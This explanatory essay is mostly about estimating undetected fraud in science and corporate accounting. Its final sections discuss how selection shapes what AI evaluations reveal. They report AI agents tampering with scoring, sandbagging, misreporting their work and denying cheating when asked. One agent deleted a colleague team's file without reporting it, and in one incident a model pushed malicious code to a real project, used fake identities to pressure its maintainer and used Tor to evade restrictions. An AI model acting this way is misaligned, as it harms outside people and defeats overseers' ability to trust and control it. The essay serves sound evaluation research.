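| 88% | 32% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 23% | 7.2% |
| 70% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 64% | 0% | 2.8% |

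All the Chinese flags could be mistakes only if the program flagged more than a third of sound Chinese papers. That seems unlikely, but a false alarm rate of 10 or 20 percent does not. Even 2.8 percent isn't a firm minimum, because the program flagged 3.9 percent of papers outside China, and a false alarm rate of about 4 percent there would explain all those flags.

Scancar and colleagues suggest manually verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers. Another remedy is to match each fake with an ordinary paper, as *Retractions Revisited* (2026) did to study the language of fraud. It paired 800 fraudulent papers with unretracted ones from the same journal and year, almost always on the same topic. A program trained on such pairs couldn't succeed by recognising a prestigious journal or a fashionable gene. However, some of the matched papers may be undetected fakes.

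In *Predicting retracted research*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2025) trained programs to recognise retracted papers. The programs seemed to rely on similar shortcuts, such as the year of publication and the author's country, rather than on flaws in the research. They classified only about 60 to 70 percent of papers correctly in samples where half the papers had been retracted. This task was harder than that of Scancar and colleagues, though, because it covered retractions in general.

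### Fakes that look different

Overestimating sensitivity has the opposite effect. If the program misses more fakes than the tests suggest, the true prevalence is higher than the estimate.

The sensitivity of 87 percent applies to fakes that resemble those already exposed. The resemblance may be very close in the Retraction Watch test, because journals often retract paper-mill products in batches and the team divided the retracted papers at random between training and testing. Papers from the same batch, perhaps written from the same template, could therefore have ended up in both sets. The sleuths' lists provide a more independent test, but they also consist mostly of Chinese papers on similar topics.

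Scancar and colleagues also tried the program on 873 papers that other researchers had found by checking laboratory materials. These papers named cell lines that nobody could verify or gave the wrong genetic sequences for their experiments. The program flagged 630 of them (72 percent) without any information about these errors.

This is some evidence that the program detects more than the specific templates it was trained on. But the 72 percent doesn't measure sensitivity, because honest researchers also make such mistakes. The program may also have flagged papers for their subject matter, since many paper-mill products are about genes in cancer cells. To rule that out, someone would have to check how often it flags papers that study the same genes but use correct materials.

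If the true sensitivity were 72 percent and specificity 99.1 percent, the estimated prevalence would rise from 10.4 to 12.6 percent. With a sensitivity of 50 percent, estimated prevalence would be 18 percent. Neither test can show how low the true sensitivity is, because the test sets don't include fakes that nobody has recognised.

The program's sensitivity may vary with a paper's publication year. Papers from 2014 and 2015 made up 25 percent of the fakes it missed but only 8 percent of the test papers. The number of flagged papers also fell slightly after 2022. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have acted against paper mills, that PubMed may not yet have listed all recent papers, or that the mills may have switched to new templates after the rise of AI. If the mills switched templates, the drop would not mean fewer fakes. To avoid helping the mills adapt, the team has kept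 the program private, and the three journals now trying it don't tell authors when it flags a manuscript.

A classifier trained on caught cases is best at finding more cases of the same kind. It can greatly expand the record, because it can search millions of papers that no sleuth has looked at. But it can't measure other kinds of fraud. A classifier trained on paper-mill templates could miss Diederik Stapel's papers, for instance, because their abstracts need not resemble those templates.

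### Papers that cite retracted papers

Investigators can also search for fakes by following citations. Paper mills often cite their own papers, so a paper that cites retracted work may be worth checking. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, has built a tool that flags such papers, and he has posted comments on more than 1,700 of them.

In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) tested the idea more strictly than most classifiers have been tested. The study took 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023, used only the citations and retractions known at the end of January 2024, and then counted how many of the papers journals had retracted by October 2026. The cutoff prevents a program from benefiting from later information.

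Journals retracted 0.035 percent of the papers that cited no retracted work, 0.27 percent of those that cited one retracted paper, and 0.51 percent of those that cited two. These rates differ partly because journals retract whole batches of papers that cite one another. But even within the same journal and year, papers that cited retracted work had about three times the odds of later retraction.

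Citing retracted work is a real signal that a paper may be retracted, but it would miss most retractions. Of the 4,323 papers that journals later retracted, 84 percent cited no retracted paper. Among the 1,000 papers that cited the most retracted work, journals retracted only nine. Many of those 1,000 were review articles, which have long reference lists and are seldom retracted. Without reviews, the number rises to 22.

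Some of the other 978 papers may be frauds that nobody has caught. The study measures only how well citations predict what journals will do. A signal that detected a new kind of fraud would score badly on this test until others recognised that fraud.

The best predictor also changed within four months. Mohasel Arjomandi repeated the test with a starting date of September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions. For that period, ranking papers by their journal's past retraction rate worked best, and journals retracted 6.8 percent of the top 1,000. With the January 2024 starting date, the same ranking yielded one retraction in 1,000. A program that predicts well during a wave of mass retractions may therefore be almost useless afterward.

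### References to papers that do not exist

Researchers can also count a single defect that leaves little room for dispute, such as an invented reference. AI writing tools sometimes produce these, with plausible titles and authors. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched for such references in 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026.

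CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes software that looked up each reference's identification number in PubMed and compared the title on record with the title in the reference list. If the titles didn't match, the software searched four databases for the reference. It classed the reference as fabricated if none of the four contained it, and as an ordinary error if the paper existed under a different number. About 91 percent of its findings were correct.

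The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

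The true rate of fabricated references is probably higher. The software could check only references with a PubMed number, which left out 23 percent of all references. An invented paper has no genuine number, so a larger share of the unchecked references may well be fabricated.

But the count does not measure fraud in the usual sense. A careless author may let a chatbot fill in the reference list of a real experiment, and someone who invents an experiment can cite only real papers. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* notes that a citation is not normally data, so inventing one would not at first seem to count as fabrication or falsification, but it argues for an exception when citations function as data.

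For the same reason, the tenfold rise is evidence that more authors use AI without checking its output, not that ten times as many authors invent results.

Even obvious defects rarely lead to a correction. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

### Sabel's 300,000 fake papers a year

In 2023, much cruder methods produced much larger totals. Bernhard Sabel, a neuropsychologist in Germany who edits a journal, looked for simple features that could distinguish fake papers from genuine ones. He first sent questionnaires to the researchers who had written 44 suspicious articles and 48 unsuspicious ones. Only 45 percent of the first group replied, compared with 96 percent of the second. His team used the differences between the groups to develop rules for flagging papers. One rule flagged any paper whose author used a private email address and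 worked at a hospital.

Sabel told Iowa Public Radio, in *Fake studies in academic journals may be more common than previously thought*, that his indicators flagged 28 percent of biomedical papers from 2020, or more than 300,000. He extrapolated to about half a million fakes a year across all of science, but said the true figure might be only half as high. Semafor's *A third of scientific papers may be fraudulent* (2023) based its headline on the rate in neuroscience alone, and gave a rate of 24 percent for medicine.

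These totals treat flagged papers as fakes, but the rules also flagged many genuine papers. Many honest doctors work at hospitals and use private email addresses. Sabel's team tested the rule about email addresses and hospitals on 400 known fakes and 400 presumably genuine papers from the same journals. It flagged 86 percent of the fakes and 44 percent of the genuine papers. Adding a third indicator, citations of other flagged papers, changed those figures to 90 and 37 percent.

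In a later version of the study, the team used the rule about email addresses and hospitals to estimate the rate for 2020. It flagged 11 percent of papers, which reduced the total to about 150,000 a year. But correcting for the rule's error rates gives a prevalence of (0.11 − 0.44) ÷ (0.86 − 0.44), or minus 79 percent. That is impossible, so the error rates measured in testing can't apply to the wider literature. The false alarm rate there must be far lower than 44 percent, because the rule flagged only 11 percent of all papers. Without knowing that rate, nobody can convert the 11 percent into a number of fakes.

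ScienceAlert wrongly reported that of every 100 papers the tool flagged, about 63 were fake and 37 were authentic. The 37 percent was actually the share of genuine papers that the tool flagged. If 100 of 1,000 papers were fake, a tool that flagged 90 percent of fakes and 37 percent of genuine papers would flag 90 fakes and 333 genuine papers, so only 21 percent of the flagged papers would be fake.

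A critic quoted in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience journal retracts 13 papers at once* called the method "a coin flip". That understates its accuracy, since a coin would flag fake and genuine papers equally often. Sabel replied that he wanted to show editors which papers deserved a closer look, which is a reasonable defence of using the tool to sort manuscripts. He also said the problem would be huge "if you even accept half of our estimates", but that doesn't help establish the total, because nothing in the study shows that half is the right fraction.

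### Heathers's one paper in seven

James Heathers estimated that one paper in seven is fake, according to passages from his paper quoted in its open reviews, which Kathryn Zeiler's *Editorial Assessment* introduces. The 12 studies he used gave 16 separate estimates with a median of 13.95 percent, and nine of them fell between 13.4 and 16.9 percent. He considered the estimates too different to combine formally, so he rounded the result to one in seven. He described the collection of studies as "frankly, haphazard".

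As Fanelli objected, the studies measured different things, and some did not distinguish a paper with one fake element from one that was fake throughout. Heathers saw the similarity of their results as a point in their favour, but that would hold only if they had measured the same thing in representative samples. Changing the mix of fields or methods could easily change the median.

Jennifer Byrne, a coauthor of the cancer study, reviewed Heathers's paper and objected to his claim that false positives were almost certainly rare. She pointed out that the false positive rate depends on the method, and that software whose results nobody checks may perform very differently from a person. She also noted that Heathers sometimes counted plagiarism as fakery, although a plagiarised paper may contain sound data.

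Other reviewers questioned whether Fanelli's figure of 2 percent, which Heathers wanted to replace, makes scientists think fraud is rare. Raphaël Levy and two colleagues examined 737 passages that cite Fanelli's study and found that 72 percent didn't mention the figure. Of the 204 passages that did, 170 correctly described it as the share of scientists who admit to misconduct.

None of the reviewers accepted the estimate of one in seven. Zeiler, the paper's editor, concluded that it could be too high or too low and recommended changing the title to reflect those doubts. Gowri Gopalakrishna, who led the Dutch survey, told Retraction Watch that a single total may help get a government's attention but that researchers need separate figures for each field.

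Heathers replied that waiting for funding for large, systematic studies would take far too long. He also suspected that even a very thorough review would reach the same figure. But a review can only summarise existing studies, and Byrne doubts that anyone has a reliable estimate for even one field. She would first work out what data such an estimate requires, then collect them one field at a time.

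## Can overlap between detectors, or a sudden burst of scrutiny, reveal what was missed?

Estimating hidden fraud requires knowing how many fakes a check misses. Two searches of the same papers can provide that figure even if both are incomplete, because each finds cases that the other could have found. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by netting some from a lake, marking them and putting them back, then seeing what share of a second catch is marked. The method is called capture-recapture after this use.

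### Two lists of the same frauds

Suppose a set of papers contains *N* frauds. One sleuth finds *n*₁ of them. A second sleuth, working separately, finds *n*₂, and *m* cases are on both lists. If the first sleuth is as likely to find the second one's cases as any other frauds, the share of the second list that the first sleuth also found should match the share of all frauds that the first sleuth found:

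*m* ÷ *n*₂ = *n*₁ ÷ *N*

Solving for *N* gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

If the lists contain 200 and 150 cases, with 30 in common, the first sleuth found a fifth of the second's cases. The first sleuth's 200 cases should then be a fifth of all frauds, which makes 1,000. Together they found 320 different cases (200 + 150 − 30), so 680 remain undetected. With so small an overlap, chance can change the estimate considerably. The same two sleuths could easily have had 21 or 39 cases in common, which would have given an estimate of about 1,430 or 770.

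The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Both sleuths search the same papers.
- Whoever compares the lists can tell when two entries refer to the same case.
- Every case on the lists is really a fraud.
- Neither sleuth's work influences the other's.
- Frauds that are easy for one sleuth to find are no easier than the rest for the other.

Mistaken accusations inflate the estimated total. If 50 cases on each list are honest errors, and none of them appears on both lists, the sleuths found only 150 and 100 frauds. With 30 frauds in common, the estimate drops from 1,000 to 500.

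With fraud, the bigger problem is that some cases are easier for everyone to find. Suppose 200 of 1,000 frauds are blatant and 800 are careful, and each sleuth finds half of the blatant ones and 5 percent of the careful ones.

| Kind of fraud | Number | On each list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Careful | 800 | 40 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 52 |

The formula gives 140 × 140 ÷ 52, or 377 frauds, but there are actually 1,000. The two sleuths have found 228 different cases between them, so they would estimate that about 149 remain, when the true number is 772. Each sleuth finds 37 percent of the other's cases but only 14 percent of all frauds, because both lists consist mostly of blatant frauds.

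Fraud detectors probably tend to err in this direction because most rely on the same few traces, such as a repeated image or an impossible number. They also tend to look in the same places, including papers by people already under suspicion. Another 5,000 frauds that left no trace would change neither the two lists nor the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high if the sleuths have different specialities. Suppose 500 frauds involve images and 500 involve numbers. One sleuth finds 40 percent of the image frauds and 2 percent of the others, and the second does the reverse. Each list then holds 210 cases, only 8 are on both, and the estimate is about 5,500 when the true total is 1,000. An image sleuth and a statistician could therefore produce a large overestimate, while two sleuths who both search for copied images are more likely to produce an underestimate.

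PubPeer comments and retractions are not independent lists. A comment can prompt a journal to investigate, and some sleuths comment on a paper because it cites retracted work. Suppose readers comment on 200 of 1,000 fakes, and journals retract 40 percent of those 200 but only 10 percent of the other 800. That makes 160 retractions, 80 of them of papers with comments, so the formula gives 200 × 160 ÷ 80, or 400 fakes instead of 1,000. About 35 percent of retracted papers already had a PubPeer comment, but for the same reason we can't infer that readers spot 35 percent of all fakes.

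With a third list, an analyst can check whether pairs of searchers tend to find the same cases, and correct the estimate if they do. But the correction still requires an assumption about the frauds that all three missed.

Hussinger and Pellens used capture-recapture to estimate how many people commit misconduct. A seminar abstract on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition puts the figure at about 4,000 authors in medicine and the health sciences, which they describe as much larger than the number detected. The abstract omits the lists they compared, the years covered and the margin of error, so readers can't judge from it how well the method's assumptions held.

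The estimate of 4,000 seems low compared with the surveys. If a million people publish in medicine, 4,000 is 0.4 percent of them, a fifth of the share of scientists who admit to having altered data. The estimate would be too low if the two lists favoured the same cases. That would happen if one list was of retractions and the other was of official misconduct cases, like the US Office of Research Integrity cases from 1993 to 2008 that Pellens (2018) and a colleague used in a different study. A finding of misconduct often leads to a retraction, so the overlap would be too large.

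### What happened when an auditor collapsed

A sudden increase in scrutiny can also show how much fraud people normally miss. The best-known attempt to use such an increase comes from finance. The energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. These companies all had to find a new auditor, and investors and journalists searched them for similar fraud.

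In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared 353 of these former clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds began before anyone expected the scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them.

Let *F* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the normal detection probability, and *s* the detection probability under heavy scrutiny. If former Andersen clients were as likely to cheat as other companies, then

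share caught among other companies = *F* × *d*

share caught among former Andersen clients = *F* × *s*

Dividing the first by the second cancels the unknown *F* and leaves *d* ÷ *s*. If the scrutiny exposed every fraud, *s* is 1 and the ratio equals *d*, the normal detection probability. If it exposed only 80 percent, a ratio of 0.33 would mean that *d* is about 0.27. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe their result as an upper limit on detection, and so a lower limit on hidden fraud.

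They used four measures of misconduct. The counts in the table follow from the ratios and totals they report. A restatement is a company's correction of its published accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates financial markets.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients (of 353) | Other companies (of 2,404) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
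| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues preferred the first two measures because a new auditor is more likely to find false accounts than, for example, secret price fixing. Pooling the two gave a detection probability of 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing 3.4 percent by 0.33 gives their headline result that 10 percent of large companies commit securities fraud in any year.

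That last step combines the lawsuit rate with a detection probability from other measures. Using the ratio of 0.47 from the lawsuits instead would give 7 percent. The earlier draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) put the detection probability at one quarter and the share of fraudulent companies at one in seven.

The finding that a third of frauds get caught also depends heavily on restatements, which make up 168 of its 189 cases. Dyck and colleagues say that restatements are not a measure of fraud. The fraud measure in the pair includes only seven former Andersen clients. When they left out communication and transport companies, the fraud ratio doubled to 0.59, while the restatement ratio hardly changed. The study is much better evidence that auditors miss misstated accounts than that they miss two thirds of deliberate frauds.

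### Objections to the Andersen estimate

Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, objected that the events counted as fraud include "honest mistakes, and differences of opinion about accounting treatment" (CFO Brew, 2023). Dyck replied that such events matter to investors whatever their cause. That justifies measuring them, but it doesn't make them fraud. The study calls its cases alleged fraud because the companies settled out of court and nobody proved intent. Better data would be hard to find, because admissions of accounting fraud are rare and trials that prove it are "almost nonexistent", according to *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* (Yust, Donelson and colleagues).

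Grundfest's objection also weakens the claim that the study gives a lower limit on hidden fraud. A new auditor who distrusted Andersen's work had reason to correct anything doubtful, and lawyers had reason to sue its former clients. If some of the extra cases involved sound companies under unfair suspicion, the ratio is too low, which makes the estimate of hidden fraud too high.

Andersen's clients may also have been more dishonest to begin with. If they had cheated one and a half times as often as other companies, a ratio of 0.33 would mean a detection probability of 0.5. Dyck and colleagues found little sign that they were more dishonest. Between 1998 and 2000, auditors exposed fraud at 1.9 percent of Andersen's clients and 2.0 percent of other companies. More of Andersen's clients restated their accounts (16.4 against 13.7 percent), but the difference could be due to chance. Two scores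 that use a company's accounts to predict manipulation, whether or not anyone has caught it, were no higher for Andersen's clients.

The scrutiny may instead have exposed frauds that would have come out later anyway. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, studied companies whose misstatements began in 2000 or 2001 and eventually came out. The misstatements ended sooner at former Andersen clients than at similar companies that had kept their auditor. If earlier discovery explained all the extra cases, the ratio would measure only how quickly misstatements come out, and we couldn't use it to estimate how many stay hidden for good.

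In that case, the other companies should have caught up later. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006 and found no clear difference between the groups. By their figures, about 19 percent of the other companies had restatements, compared with about 17 percent of former Andersen clients. To catch up fully, the other companies would have needed a lead of about ten percentage points, so faster discovery probably explains only part of the gap, at least up to 2006.

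### Bursts of scrutiny in science

Repeating the Andersen study with research papers would require a group of papers that came under scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their quality, and a similar group that was not scrutinized. The largest burst of scrutiny in publishing does not meet these requirements.

Wiley bought the publisher Hindawi in 2021. In September 2022, Retraction Watch reported that Hindawi would retract 511 papers from 16 journals after finding signs of manipulated peer review. Some reviews contained duplicated text, some reviewers responded extremely quickly, and a few people wrote a great many reviews. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023), and the affair cost Wiley an estimated $35 million to $40 million in revenue that financial year. The total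 for former Hindawi journals has since passed 11,000, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers*.

These papers were suspect before the mass retractions began. Most came from special issues, which guest editors often run and scammers had notoriously exploited. The investigations followed complaints from Hindawi's own editors and from sleuths who had noticed incoherent text and irrelevant references, according to Medical Brief. In *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, James Heathers (writing as jamesclaims) says several public reports of problems at Hindawi journals appeared before either publisher took notice.

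Hindawi has retracted 320 of every 10,000 papers and Elsevier 4. Hindawi's special issues attracted paper mills, so there is no reason to expect the same share of bad papers elsewhere. If Elsevier did have the same share, and Hindawi had found all of its own bad papers, the Andersen formula would put Elsevier's detection probability at 4 ÷ 320, or about 1 percent, and 3.2 percent of Elsevier's papers would deserve retraction. Many of the retraction notices concern compromised peer review, which doesn't prove that the authors invented data.

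The clean-up does show that ordinary editorial checks can miss thousands of bad papers. The same businesses were also active elsewhere. Wiley alerted other publishers to "bad actors" in their systems, according to the *Wiley statement* (2023). Wiley has also retracted more than 200 papers from the *International Wound Journal*, which never belonged to Hindawi.

Running new image software over old papers could come closer to the Andersen study. An author who copied a blot in 2005 could not have prepared for a program released in 2022, and an investigator can run the program on every paper in a group. The share of confirmed fakes that journals had already acted on would then estimate how likely journals are to detect fakes of that kind. That share was 5 percent in Aquarius and colleagues' audit of brain haemorrhage studies, but the field was already suspect. A random sample of old biology papers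 would avoid that problem.

The closest match so far is a change of policy at *Anaesthesia*, which began routinely asking for patients' data. Before the change, Carlisle probably missed about five in six of the flawed trials that he could have recognised with the data. This estimate uses the same reasoning as the Andersen study. It compares the same seven countries before and after the change, so higher fraud rates in those countries would not distort it. But it covers errors as well as fraud, and it assumes that flawed trials were equally common among submissions in both periods.

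Investigations of a caught author's other papers are less useful for this purpose because they cover only people already under suspicion. The inquiry into Fujii's papers showed how much journals had missed in one man's work, but it provided no evidence about authors who haven't been exposed.

An investigation that started for an unrelated reason would be more informative, but the people investigated may still not be typical. For example, a Radboud University professor was dismissed for invoice fraud, and the professor's manipulated data came to light afterward. Someone who cheats on invoices may be more likely than most to cheat on data.

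### Modelling cheating and detection together

Without a burst of scrutiny, researchers can try to estimate the rates of cheating and detection separately with a statistical model. One equation gives the chance that someone cheats, and another gives the chance that an investigator catches a cheat. The data include only cases in which both happened.

If regulators catch 4 percent of large companies and 2 percent of small ones, large companies may cheat twice as often, or regulators may be twice as likely to detect their cheating. Company size could affect both the rate of cheating and the chance of detection, so the model needs a factor that affects only one of them to tell them apart.

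In tax audits, the examiner can be that factor. Suppose two examiners are each randomly assigned 1,000 similar returns that no one has looked at yet. One finds evasion in 200 and the other in 100. The taxpayers did not know who would check their returns, so the difference must come from the examiners, and the first is twice as good at detecting evasion.

That comparison still doesn't show how much evasion there is. The 200 evaders the first examiner found could be all of those in the pile, or a fifth of 1,000. Estimating the level requires another assumption, such as that the best examiners miss nothing or that evasion follows a particular statistical pattern. The Andersen study uses the first kind of assumption, that heavy scrutiny exposed everything.

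Feinstein (1991), in *An econometric analysis of income tax evasion and its detection*, used US tax audits from 1982 and 1985 to estimate a separate detection rate for each of 43 examiners in each year. He assumed that the unexplained variation in both evasion and detection followed a bell curve, and that examiners never saw evasion where there was none. He estimated that the average examiner detected about half of the money people had hidden, and that total evasion in 1985 was 1.96 times the detected amount, give or take 0.49. The examiners clearly differed in skill, but Feinstein urged caution about the absolute detection rates because the data may not be enough to determine them.

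Models of this kind can explain why two groups have equally clean records. Li, Makaew and Winton, in *Cheating in China*, studied enforcement against companies listed in China between 1990 and 2010. Regulators took less action against companies based in the birth city of the market regulator's chair or vice chair, and against companies in government-supported industries. According to the model, companies in those birth cities cheated more but were much less likely to be caught, whereas those in supported industries cheated less.

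Li and colleagues say a model can separate the two explanations only if it includes information about events after the cheating. An unexpected fall in a company's share price, for instance, may attract investigators but cannot have influenced an earlier decision to falsify the accounts. But if managers saw the fall coming and cheated to hide it, the price would be connected with both cheating and detection, and researchers using the model could mistake one for the other.

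Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, showed that such models can fail badly. They simulated data on 2,000 companies, so they knew the true chance that each had cheated, and fitted a widely used joint model. When the data followed the pattern the model assumed, its estimates were accurate. When they replaced the straight-line relationships with wavy ones, the estimates were far off, and a researcher with real data would have no true values to check them against.

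Hahn and colleagues chose to state their assumptions about detection and vary them. They had 25,889 annual records from US companies between 2004 and 2010, and the SEC had cited misconduct in 0.5 percent. They assumed that the SEC discovers 30 percent of misconduct on average, with a higher rate at companies that attract news coverage or where employees can earn a reward for reporting it. Under eight versions of these assumptions, the estimated prevalence never exceeded 15 percent. Dividing the 0.5 percent by the average detection rate would give 1.7 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from companies that the SEC seldom notices, where one detected case can imply many hidden ones.

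Hahn and colleagues noted that an early version of the Andersen study had reached a similar result, but they did not treat this as strong confirmation. They argued that "there is only so much information in the available data", so studies that make similar assumptions about detection will reach similar answers. Dyck and colleagues later listed Hahn's 15 percent among the estimates that roughly matched their own, although the 2014 paper gives it as an upper limit. Dyck and colleagues also cite a model by Zakolyukina in which 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6 percent of manipulation is detected. That model defines misconduct more broadly, which may explain some of the difference between its estimates and theirs.

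A joint model of scientific fraud would need an equivalent of the tax examiner, something that affects detection but is unrelated to fraud itself. Some journal editors are better than others at spotting fakes, but at *PLOS ONE* the choice of editor was also connected with fraud, because some editors and authors sent their papers to one another. A journal could avoid this problem by assigning manuscripts to image checkers at random after submission. If one checker found twice as many confirmed fakes as another, the journal would know that the second had missed at least half, but not how many had got past both.

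## How does selection shape the misbehaviour seen in AI evaluations?

Unlike journal editors, researchers who test AI systems can give a system the opportunity to cheat, record everything it does, and repeat the test as often as they like. But the cases that reach the public are still a filtered sample.

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI system tasks, then record and score its behaviour. Many systems work as agents, which run commands, edit files and use websites over many steps. One attempt at a task is called a run, and the log of a run is called a transcript.

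An AI agent may cheat, for example by altering the program that scores it. It may also report work it never did, deliberately perform badly so that testers underestimate it, or act without permission, for example by breaking into a computer unrelated to the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, defines cheating broadly as any shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. A flagged run is therefore more like a duplicated image in a paper than a finding of misconduct, because it does not establish intent.

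### Which cases become public

As in science, a case has to pass several filters before it is published. Someone has to build a scenario that allows the misbehaviour, and the agent has to misbehave in it. A monitor, either a person or a program, has to flag the transcript. A reviewer then has to confirm the flag, and the tester or developer has to publish the case.

The choice of scenario can reverse a comparison between two models. OpenAI tested whether two of its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. The test drew on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models for UK AISI in 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone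 outside the exercise.

| Model | Went beyond its target (OpenAI's test) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (UK AISI's test) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (newer) | 0% | 32% |

Someone who saw only OpenAI's test would conclude that the newer model was much safer, but UK AISI's test suggests the opposite. The tests counted different acts, and both may be accurate for their own scenarios. In 89 percent of UK AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra also wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would have on the real internet.

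A scenario can also give misbehaviour no chance to appear. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models work as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. But two of the models often refused to do the work, and a refusal is weak evidence of whether the model would have sabotaged the task. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, built high-stakes scenarios in which models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

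A monitor may miss some misbehaviour, which is why UK AISI describes the cheating rates from its hacking tests as lower bounds. It used another language model to read the test transcripts, and adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. However, the rates are lower bounds only if the attempts the monitor flagged were real. NIST, the US standards agency, guarded against false alarms in its own review of agent tests by having people confirm every case of successful cheating.

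Asking models whether they cheated can't replace monitoring them. When UK AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. UK AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating. That is reassuring about the care its reviewers take, but they couldn't know about cheating they had missed.

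The incidents a company reports also depend on which of its records it searches. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The company found that set only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe, but that result doesn't show how many milder incidents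 the transcripts contained.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent of runs, so rates can also differ widely among models from one company.

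The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A check on the files can catch this whatever the agent writes about it. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch this way, because an agent can do poor work without touching the scoring or crossing a boundary.

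Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8 percent could mean that an agent cheats about once in 125 runs in every scenario, or that it cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the rate would depend heavily on whether Gray Swan had included that scenario. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and an agent that cheats a fifth of the time has a 33 percent chance of not cheating in any of the five runs.

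Gray Swan has two policies that reduce selection. It publishes every result, so a developer can't hold back a bad one, and it keeps the test items private so that they stay out of new models' training data. But because the items are private, outsiders can't judge whether a flagged act deserved to count as cheating.

### How the July incident came to light

UK AISI detected its most serious case because of unusual network traffic. In late July 2026, it was testing seven models on hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On the morning of 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

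Staff looked at the transcript and found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The model had created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public had already grown suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

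Mythos 5 had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. If it had not needed to, the alert might never have come. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, but UK AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The discovery resembles the Radboud University case, in which an invoice fraud led colleagues to the manipulated data.

UK AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's single long effort, so the number of actions is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

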